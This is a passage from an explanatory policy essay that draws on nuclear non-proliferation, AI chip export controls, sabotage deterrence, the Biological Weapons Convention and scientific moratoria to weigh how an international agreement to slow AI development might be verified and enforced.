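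Companies that openly work on AI are easier to watch. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside them, as American regulators have done at every nuclear power plant since 1978. Another proposal is to have AI read all of a company's code and flag only possible violations for inspectors. Inspectors would need to be sure that the company had submitted all its code and that nobody could fool the AI.

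Inspectors can also look for the results of secret research. Someone who finds a better training method on a few hidden chips will eventually want to use it on many more, and the largest data centres would be under inspection. If an unfamiliar method turned up in the training code there, inspectors could ask where it came from. This check would not work if the cheater had enough hidden chips to do the larger training run as well.

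### Whether inspections can start before the devices are ready

Many people who doubt that an AI agreement is possible soon think that reliable, privacy-preserving hardware has to come first. They argue that governments will not expose their companies' secrets to a rival, and that the devices meant to protect those secrets cannot yet withstand attack by a determined state. The Oxford report supports part of this argument. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work and that an agreement may have to cover that work. They think inspectors and interviews would be quick to set up and politically useful, but they would not let an agreement depend on these methods alone, because they can be unreliable and can expose secrets.

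Choussat and Khoja disagree in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (AI Frontiers, August 2026). They propose *whole-lab inspection*, in which the United States and China would each place inspectors inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use, but could not change anything. Most AI companies already record much of this for their own use, so Choussat and Khoja think giving inspectors access could be as simple as sharing a login.

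The proposal has a clear advantage over devices because an inspector who can read the work logs and question the staff has a much better chance of finding out whether a company is letting AI systems do AI research on their own. A sensor may be able to distinguish training from inference, but it would struggle to detect automated research. Scher and Thiergart similarly find that more access can often make up for missing technology. Choussat and Khoja also want better devices, and expect a slowdown to provide time to develop them. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether governments would accept the exposure that inspections bring until those devices are ready.

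### Whether access would cost little because secrets already leak

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors would reveal little that a rival could not get anyway. Employees change companies, publish research and discuss breakthroughs on internal message boards. States can also hack AI companies or bribe and threaten their staff.

This argument is plausible but incomplete, because it includes no estimate of how much leaks or how quickly, and speed matters in a race. If a rival usually learns about a new training method after six months, an inspector who reports it the same week takes away nearly all of the inventor's lead. Spies also get only part of what they want and cannot always tell whether it is accurate. Inspectors with access to the code would see the whole method and the records of what had failed.

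Besides training methods, inspectors could learn other secrets from a company's internal messages, including weaknesses in its security, information about its customers, and its work for its own government's armed forces. American and Chinese inspectors would work directly for rival governments, so each side would have to assume that some of the other's inspectors were spies, as some on the UN teams in Iraq were.

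Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Russian inspectors counted each other's warheads for decades. But counting warheads does not reveal how to build better ones, and the INF Treaty's negotiators took care to limit what inspectors could see with an X-ray scanner. This precedent supports letting inspectors count chips more than letting them read code.

A slowdown would reduce the value of some secrets. A better training method is worth less if neither side may use it in a large training run, though it becomes valuable again if the agreement collapses. The side with better methods would also lose more from mutual access than the side that is behind. If secrets leaked as easily as Choussat and Khoja suggest, spies would probably learn of violations too, and inspectors would be less necessary.

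Governments may also refuse to open some sites. A reader commenting on a copy of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* on the forum LessWrong objected that a classified site would never appear on the inspectors' list. The reply was that tracking where chips go could keep significant numbers of them out of secret sites, and that other states could punish a refusal, if necessary by sabotage. The proposal therefore still depends on an accurate chip count. Sabotaging a rival's military data centre could also start the kind of conflict an agreement is meant to prevent.

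The claim that giving inspectors access has few drawbacks is therefore most convincing for data centres, where they could count chips and check cables without reading any code. That would be enough to enforce some limits on large training runs at known sites. Enforcing a ban on particular kinds of research would require much more access, and governments have more reason to insist on privacy-preserving tools before agreeing to it.

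## Keeping a technology from spreading: nuclear weapons and AI chips

Inspections mostly help rivals jointly limit a technology they already have. *Non-proliferation* means stopping a technology from spreading to states or groups that do not have it, so most of the burden falls on them. Nuclear weapons are the main example. The United States is also trying to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips, though China never agreed to go without them.

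### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan under which no country would have them. The plan built on the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal for a UN authority over nuclear materials. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no member of the Security Council could veto them. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working.

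The Soviet Union would therefore have had to open its territory and abandon its bomb programme first, then trust the Americans to disarm. Its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries destroy their bombs before agreeing on controls. That would have required the Americans to disarm with no way to catch cheaters. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it.

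A better timetable would probably not have saved the plan. In the magazine Asterisk, the nuclear policy specialist Carl Robichaud quotes Gromyko's later view that Stalin would never have given up building a bomb and knew that President Truman would not give his up either.

The United States also tried secrecy, with a 1946 law that restricted almost all information about making bombs or their materials. But Soviet spies had already obtained much of it, and according to an excerpt in BlueDot Impact's compilation, Hiroshima had revealed the greatest secret, that a bomb was possible. In 1949 American intelligence predicted a Soviet bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one within months of that prediction.

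### The bargain of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

In the 1950s the United States began sharing civilian nuclear technology through its Atoms for Peace programme. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, concludes that the programme probably sped up the spread of nuclear weapons but also produced important parts of the system that later contained them, including the IAEA.

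By the mid-1960s both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, and they worked together on the NPT despite the Cold War. Its members made four main promises:

- The five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 would not help others to get one.
- All other members would never acquire one, and would let the IAEA check their civilian nuclear material.
- Members would share civilian nuclear technology.
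- Members would pursue negotiations on nuclear disarmament "in good faith".

The last promise has no deadline. The two superpowers still had about 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended. The world total has since fallen to roughly 12,000, but none of the five states has disarmed. Countries without the bomb have some reason to feel that only they have kept their side of the bargain.

The treaty also lets members enrich uranium for power stations. A state can therefore come close to building a bomb without breaking the rules, then leave the treaty on three months' notice. Under the basic inspection agreement, states declare which sites and materials the IAEA may check. After the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq, Romania and North Korea, the IAEA introduced a stricter agreement called the Additional Protocol. It is voluntary, and Robichaud counts 140 states that have accepted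 it.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looked weak at first. France and China stayed out until 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. But membership grew from 46 countries to 91 by 1975, and has since reached 191.

### How the forecasts turned out

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. He relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, who named eight countries that might acquire them by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had them by then. India tested a device in 1974 and South Africa later built six bombs, but the other four never built any.

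Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. Vermeer counts ten that have ever built or acquired them, including South Africa, though dozens could have. Forecasters mostly assumed that any country able to build a bomb would do so. Their forecasts helped persuade governments to act, so their mistake does not prove that the danger was imaginary.

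### Why so few states built the bomb

A government deciding whether to build a bomb can compare what it would gain with what the attempt would cost:

**gain = chance of success × value of the bomb − cost of the programme − chance of getting caught × penalty**

Suppose a bomb is worth 100 to a state. A programme costs 30 and has a 60% chance of success, and there is a 50% chance that other countries find out and impose a penalty of 40. The expected gain is 60 − 30 − 20 = 10, so the state goes ahead. The table shows how various measures change the expected gain, and what happens if a hostile neighbour gets the bomb first, which doubles the value of having one.

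| Measure | Gain, no armed neighbour | Gain, armed and hostile neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 70 |
| Supplier controls raise the cost to 45 | −5 | 55 |
| The penalty doubles to 80 | −10 | 50 |
| An ally's protection halves the value of a bomb | −20 | 10 |
| All three | −55 | −25 |

Any one of these measures dissuades a state that only mildly wants a bomb. If the state's neighbour is armed, no single measure is enough, and even controls and penalties together leave a gain of 35. The state gives up only if an ally also protects it. Pakistan's leader Zulfikar Ali Bhutto was thinking of India when he said his people would "eat grass or leaves" if necessary to get a bomb.

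Technical difficulty does little to explain why some of the richest countries have no nuclear weapons. Japan and Germany could have built a bomb decades ago, and North Korea, one of the poorest countries in the world, has built one. The hardest step is making the highly enriched uranium or plutonium, so suppliers concentrated their controls on that step.

India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor Canada supplied for peaceful purposes. In response, exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA inspection, and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Such controls work only if every important supplier applies them, since a buyer will otherwise go to the least strict one. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan got around them with a smuggling network that sold enrichment technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The controls still made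 a bomb slower and more expensive to build, and gave spies more time to notice the effort.

Alliances better explain restraint among the countries most able to build a bomb. Japan and most of Western Europe had American protection, and the Soviet Union suppressed any nuclear ambitions among its allies. In the 1970s, the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their weapons programmes, and both depended too heavily on American support to refuse. This restraint therefore weakens if allies stop believing they will get help.

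Sanctions have a mixed record against determined governments, though the threat of them may have discouraged others from starting weapons programmes. Robichaud thinks a shared norm against acquiring nuclear weapons may matter more than alliances, controls or threats. Regional treaties that ban the weapons, beginning with Latin America's in 1967, helped neighbours reassure each other. But the norm's effect is hard to measure, because a country with no use for a bomb would sign the NPT and do without one whether or not it felt bound by it.

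### States that gave up weapons or programmes

South Africa decided in 1989 to dismantle its bombs, as its border wars and isolation were ending. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up Soviet weapons left on their territory in return for economic aid and security assurances, although Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003 and 2004 in exchange for better relations with the West.

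Later events may discourage other states from disarming. Russia, which had promised to respect Ukraine's borders, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. In 2011 NATO aircraft helped Libyan rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and North Korean officials have since cited his fall as a reason to keep their own weapons. Neither case proves that a bomb would have prevented the attack, but a government that disarms has to consider what its partners will do once it can no longer threaten them.

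### North Korea's exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found signs that it had extracted more plutonium than it had declared. The next year it announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the decision a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 agreement, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors.

The agreement collapsed in 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in 2006. The UN did little about the withdrawal but imposed sanctions after the test. An attack would have been very risky, because North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. China, North Korea's most important trading partner, also did not want its neighbour to collapse.

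The freeze still stopped known plutonium production for about eight years, during which North Korea could otherwise have made material for many bombs. Critics of the freeze argue that North Korea used the time to start a second programme.

### The use of force against Iran

Iran agreed in 2015 to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% usually used in bombs. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined in. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026).

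But inspectors then lost track of the uranium. The IAEA's last estimate, 440.9 kg, dates from the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). About 42 kg of uranium enriched to 60% is enough for one bomb if a state enriches it further, so the stockpile could supply about ten bombs. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on June 12, which inspectors had planned to visit the next day. They still do not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

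A second war began on February 28, 2026, and brought more strikes on nuclear sites, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June, the head of the IAEA expected inspections to resume under an interim deal between the United States and Iran (Pandey, 2026, *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume*). They had not resumed at the bombed sites by November 19, and the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iranian members of parliament were debating withdrawal from the NPT and a change in nuclear doctrine, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

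The strikes clearly delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale. It is much less clear whether they made an Iranian bomb less likely, because they may also have convinced Iranian leaders that they need one. Israel's 2007 strike on a secret reactor in Syria seems to have ended that country's programme, but research by the historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer suggests that Israel's 1981 strike on an Iraqi reactor led Saddam Hussein to start a larger and more secret effort.

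### American controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them to China since October 2022. The rules require American companies to get a licence and also cover many foreign products made with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands introduced their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China.

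Restricting chipmaking machines matters more in the long run than restricting chips, because a factory can add more computing power every year, while a shipment of chips adds a fixed amount.

The limits on chips depend on performance, so Nvidia was at first able to design the H800, a chip with connections just slow enough to comply, and sell it to Chinese companies. A second rule in 2023 closed this loophole and required a licence to sell controlled chips anywhere in the world to companies based in China and certain other countries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* explains.

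American policy has moved back and forth since then. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Trump administration declined to enforce. In January 2026 the Trump administration also stopped presuming it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200, and began deciding case by case. Exporters had to allow independent testing and certify that American buyers had enough chips, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*.

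The government tightened the rules again on November 16, 2026. Chinese companies could previously avoid the controls by renting chips in data centres outside China. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip speed. An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. At the chip speeds assumed earlier, that many chips would take a little over a year to do 10²⁵ operations.

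The new rule took effect on November 19. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass the chips on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also formally cancelled most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its controls on exporting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a finished AI system.

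### How well the controls work

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. The best evidence that the controls hurt these companies is how much they want the chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on chips rather than a lack of money. In May 2026, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society wrote in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that Chinese chips were still no real substitute for the restricted ones in some kinds of AI work.

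Yet DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which was competitive with the best American models of 2024, on about 2,000 H800s. This is partly evidence that the rule was badly drawn, since Nvidia sold those chips legally. It also suggests that skilled engineers can make up for some of the missing hardware.

Smuggling is a further weakness. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s working together, they could do about 4 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, roughly 20 times what GPT-4 probably took to train. American authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and a large buyer of Nvidia chips, since 2024 as part of a broader inquiry into the diversion of chips to China, according to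 *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

China is also making its own AI chips, led by Huawei. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories must use slower and more wasteful methods for the most advanced chips. Huawei got some of its earlier supply from abroad, when TSMC unknowingly made more than two million Huawei processors for a customer that passed them on. The November rule therefore also makes it harder for factories to accept orders from chip designers that the American government has not approved.

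Supporters of the controls say they prolong China's lag in chipmaking. Critics say the controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a home market and so help a competitor emerge sooner. China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022, so it would probably have pursued independence anyway. But the controls gave private Chinese companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips, a strong reason to help.

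*Distillation* is another way around the hardware problem. A company sends many questions to a stronger AI model, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The new model can pick up skills that the original developer used far more computing power to produce. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

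Developers can block suspicious accounts, but the answers used for distillation are ordinary text, similar to what paying customers receive. A company that uses distillation still needs chips to train its model and serve users, and it cannot copy a system that the developer keeps to itself. Distillation therefore helps a follower stay close behind more than it helps that follower take the lead.

A bomb needs about as much plutonium now as it did decades ago, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for an AI system of a given ability. If training a dangerous system takes 100,000 chips today and that number halves every year, it will take about 100 chips in ten years. Chip controls can delay the spread of a particular capability, but even perfect enforcement would not prevent it forever.

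### Whether denial helps or harms cooperation

Export controls could help bring about an agreement to slow AI. A government short of chips expects to do worse in a race, so it finds a mutual pause more attractive. The controls also give the United States something to trade. China might accept limits and inspections in return for chips, much as the NPT's members accepted them partly to gain access to nuclear power technology.

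Export controls can reward China for restraint only if the United States is willing to sell it chips in return. If American leaders want to keep their lead whatever China does, the controls offer no such reward. The United States has also loosened its controls without asking for restraint. The conditions on H200 chip sales concerned American supply, testing and customers, and did not limit AI development.

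Chinese leaders may also conclude that the aim of the controls is dominance. Even in a trust dilemma, a government that thinks its rival wants to win will expect a race and join it. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, warns of a cycle in which each control brings retaliation. China has already used its control over rare earths, metals that many industries need.

Even lifting a control may not restore trust, and access to chips that either government can cut off within months is a poor basis for a long-term bargain. After Washington approved H200 sales, Beijing held up purchases because some officials feared becoming dependent on American chips. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the third quarter of 2026. It then stopped shipping them, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

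The November controls did not prevent talks. Three days after the announcement, President Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). But they did not define the guardrails, so it is too early to say whether pressure over chips made China more willing to accept any.

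The NPT suggests a different use for such controls. The two leading nuclear powers worked together to keep the bomb from everyone else while continuing to compete with each other. The United States and China could agree to keep the most dangerous AI systems from terrorists or smaller states. They have a similar shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from Iran. Such an agreement would do little to slow the race between them, and other countries would want something in return for being left behind.

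### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. It proposes that states restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, then attack power stations or bomb data centres if those failed. Each state would hold back because it expected this response.

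Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It does not require a treaty, and they think it already describes the situation of the great powers. To make it more stable, they suggest that states make clear what they would do at each stage, build data centres away from cities and let rivals see more of what they are doing.

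In a simple model, a state carries out the threat if it expects a strike to prevent more harm than retaliation would cause. Suppose that a rival's success would do the state 100 units of harm, retaliation would do 30, and a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project. Striking is then worthwhile if the state is more than 60% sure that the project would otherwise succeed (0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30). A state that is 70% sure will strike, even though there is a 30% chance that the project would have failed anyway. If the rival protects its data centres so well that a strike has only a 25% chance of working, the threat is no longer believable, however sure the state is that the project would succeed.

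In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford questions whether states under MAIM could see a rival's progress clearly and be confident of stopping it. The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr argue in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear deterrence is misleading, because a nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see, whereas a state under MAIM would have to attack first, over a danger that may not exist.

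Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not require perfectly clear limits, and Cold War rivals also lived with ambiguity. They are partly right. If governments believe that superintelligence would give a rival permanent control over them, they will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine for it.

Iran is a discouraging precedent for using force to stop AI development. Its main enrichment plants were few and well known, inspectors had measured its uranium, and its attackers were far stronger. Yet after two rounds of strikes, nobody outside Iran can say where the uranium is. China and the United States would be harder targets, because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons and engineers can copy a trained AI model to another site far more easily than anyone can move a uranium plant.

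The threat of sabotage may also make verification harder. A state that expects a rival to attack its data centres has a strong reason to hide them, but an agreement to limit AI would require it to say where they are. Sabotage might still be useful as a last resort against a state that breaks such an agreement, but only if the threat did not stop states from declaring their data centres.

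## Restraint without enforcement: unilateral halts, scientific moratoria and the ban on biological weapons

Sanctions, export controls and sabotage restrain a state by raising its costs or destroying its work. But governments and scientists have also held back when nobody could force them to. A state acting purely in its own interest would weigh this choice much as it would weigh building a nuclear bomb, except that any penalties would be domestic and the weapon might also harm the state itself.

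Suppose a biological weapon is worth 20 to a state without nuclear weapons, but only 3 to a state that can already deter attacks with them. For either state, a programme costs 5 and the risk of infecting its own people counts as a further loss of 4, for a total of 9. The nuclear state gives up the weapon because 3 is less than 9, while the other state builds it because 20 is more than 9. The second state would hold back only if penalties at home, such as lost elections, added more than 11.

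### The American renunciation of biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. He did not ask any other country to do the same first. The American programme had just succeeded after 25 years of work, according to *Biological warfare* in Issues in Science and Technology. The military destroyed its whole stockpile over the next three years.

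In the US State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), Nixon confined the US biological programme to defensive work such as immunisation, but still allowed research into whatever "offensive aspects" scientists had to understand to plan a defence. He also told the CIA to keep watching other countries' programmes, and kept chemical weapons for retaliation.

Nixon said that biological weapons were unpredictable and might cause global epidemics. The United States could also do without them because it had nuclear weapons. Biological weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, so a country with a large nuclear arsenal had good reason to discourage everyone else from making them.

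### The convention and the secret Soviet programme

Britain had already given up its own biological weapons and was proposing a treaty to ban them. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators then removed the British draft's ban on research and its provisions for on-site verification. Other historians say the draft never provided for routine inspections. Under the final text, a country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

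At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its own programme. It came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites. Seven or eight factories stood ready to make thousands of tons of biological agents within a year if a major war seemed likely.

The Soviet Union had a huge nuclear arsenal too, so by the reasoning above it should have given up biological weapons. Nobody has fully explained why it didn't. Leitenberg notes that the delivery systems could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the targets must have been in Europe and China. He attributes the programme's survival to a small group of senior scientists, generals and defence officials, who may have gained more from it than their country did.

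The United States may also have undermined its own example. After Nixon's announcement, American agencies used a double agent until mid-1971 to tell the Soviet Union that a secret American programme was continuing. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggests that the deception may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. Leitenberg later concluded from interviews with Soviet officials and scientists that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention.

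In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments could not prove otherwise. The scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme became clear only after the director of a major laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989. By then tens of thousands of people had worked in it. If each of 30,000 workers had a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, about 30 would have done so each year. Workers in a closed and frightening state are evidently much less likely than that to report.

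American and British leaders and officials then pressed the Soviet leadership on as many as 15 occasions in 14 months. Gorbachev knew about the programme but repeatedly denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it in 1992, and Russia agreed that year to open its military laboratories to visits. Talks on arranging the visits failed in 1996, and three of the laboratories were still closed when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

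### The failed protocol and the convention in 2026

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen it with measures that included on-site inspections. By July 2001 they had a 218-page draft, according to USINFO (2001), an American government information service. On July 25 the United States rejected the draft and said no changes could make it acceptable.

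Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that American officials argued inspections would endanger companies' trade secrets and reveal too much about American biodefence. The officials also said inspectors would have almost no chance of catching a cheating state, which could work at a site it had never declared. The transparency-security trade-off is at its worst here, because a weapons laboratory can be small and look like any other. But the decision to reject the protocol was not purely technical. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated policy on the subject under President Clinton, said his administration would have embraced it.

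No other country at the talks rejected the draft, although some were also using the negotiations to weaken export controls. Most governments saw no point in going on without the United States. They could not even agree on whether a final report should blame the Americans, so no report was adopted.

It took members until 2022 to create the working group that is now discussing verification again. By late August 2026, delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5% of its draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But on verification, they are mostly negotiating the agenda for another working group, including whether any future arrangement could be legally binding. Even if they succeed this month, the agreement will provide for more talks but no inspectors. Every member has to agree, and Russia and Iran have objected in recent sessions. The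 Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference warned that "the whole process risks imploding" without an agreement.

Governments accuse each other of running biological weapons programmes, and nobody can settle the accusations. A 2025 US State Department report said that North Korea has a national offensive programme, according to Radio Free Asia's *North Korea continues to pursue covert biological weapons program* (2025), and raised concerns about Russia, Iran and China, according to The Washington Times (2025). In May 2026 Russia accused Germany of running a military biological programme in Ukraine. The Russian International Affairs Council's *Biology is Changing, and the BWC is Falling Behind* treats Germany's failure to submit its usual annual declaration this year as grounds for suspicion, but a missed declaration is weak evidence for so serious a charge.

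Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared, and CBW Events largely credits the Biological Weapons Convention. No country admits to having them. A government that has to hide its programme cannot openly train troops to use the weapons or threaten anyone with them, so the ban makes the weapons less useful even to a government that breaks it.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

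In the early 1970s, biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to another's, producing *recombinant DNA*. Some worried that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, including those that would add tumour-virus genes or new antibiotic resistance to bacteria.

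Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules matched to the risk. For riskier experiments, they would use sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed them from 1979 when the feared accidents did not happen.

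The technology was attractive, since companies were soon using it to make human insulin. But the scientists gave up little by pausing. The pause lasted about seven months, covered only some experiments, and affected a few laboratories whose scientists knew each other well. The people who asked for it were also the ones who most wanted to do the work.

The pause also did not restrain secret military research. Soviet scientists attended Asilomar while the Soviet Union was building its expanded weapons programme around the same new genetic techniques.

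### Edited babies

Editing the DNA of an embryo changes every cell of the resulting child, who can pass the change on. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to do this until it was safe and had broad public support. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime.

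The norm did not stop He, and the world found out because he wanted recognition, not because anyone caught him. But the reaction showed other scientists what they would lose by copying him. A Russian biologist announced similar plans in 2019, but Russia's health ministry opposed them and he is not known to have gone ahead.

About 75 countries had banned the practice by 2020, so national laws now support the norm. The norm has also been fairly easy to keep, since most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead. The temptation to break it would be greater if editing could make children healthier or cleverer than average. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive raised $30 million for research on embryo editing, and three scientific and industry groups called for a ten-year moratorium.

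### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life occur naturally in only one of two mirror-image forms. Scientists could in principle build a "mirror" bacterium entirely from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might not recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and other predators that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. It could then spread through people, animals and plants. They recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless strong new evidence showed they were safe, and that funders not pay for attempts.

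Some of the 38 had been working toward a mirror cell. One, the biologist Kate Adamala, gave up that research. Scientists discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Scientists still disagree about which research to stop. Mirror molecules could make long-lasting drugs, and chemists can produce small ones safely. A mirror version of the ribosome, the machinery that makes proteins, would also be useful for drugs, but it would bring a mirror cell closer.

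The researchers clearly held back because they feared the consequences, since some of them had wanted to do the work. But they thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so nobody has yet had to give up making one when they could.

### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

The research group AI Impacts has looked for technologies that people avoided even though they would bring large benefits, and it compares three of them in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*

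*Geoengineering* means deliberately altering the planet to counteract global warming, for instance by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that this would cost $1–10 billion a year and bring worldwide benefits of $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A single large country would gain only around $10 billion a year, and it would also bear the blame if rainfall shifted elsewhere.

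Scientists did much to hold back solar geoengineering early on. Until 2006, a taboo on publishing about it kept the number of papers to one or two a year. Then the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers appeared each year. Opponents still blocked both of the outdoor experiments that researchers proposed between 2010 and 2023. They argued in part that nobody had shown the method to be safe, although it is hard to show this without experiments.

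This restraint is weakening as the climate warms. Lazard, Bissett and Dyke (2025) describe growing interest in using geoengineering as an emergency remedy. That year, a British government agency announced funding for research that included small outdoor experiments.

Regulation and public opposition were the main restraints on nuclear power. Italy banned it. AI Impacts estimates that safety rules made American plants about ten times as expensive to build, and that replacing coal with nuclear power could save the United States tens of billions of dollars a year. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* reports that no American reactor begun after 1978 was finished until 2023. With few plants under construction, engineers also had little chance to learn how to build them more cheaply.

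*Human challenge trials* deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have made Covid-19 vaccines available more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives. Yet the first such trial of a Covid vaccine took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. A company that ignored medical ethics would have been ruined, and ethics boards get blamed if a volunteer dies but get little credit if a vaccine arrives early.

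### Sorting restraint from lack of interest

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), a survey by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, collects many more cases, from nuclear-powered aircraft to a Soviet forerunner of the internet. Governments dropped some of these projects because they cost too much or duplicated something else, and others because officials were fighting among themselves. Maas finds only a few cases in which moral concern, treaty commitments or public pressure seem to have decided the outcome. He still thinks the record of restraint is better than one would expect from self-interest alone.

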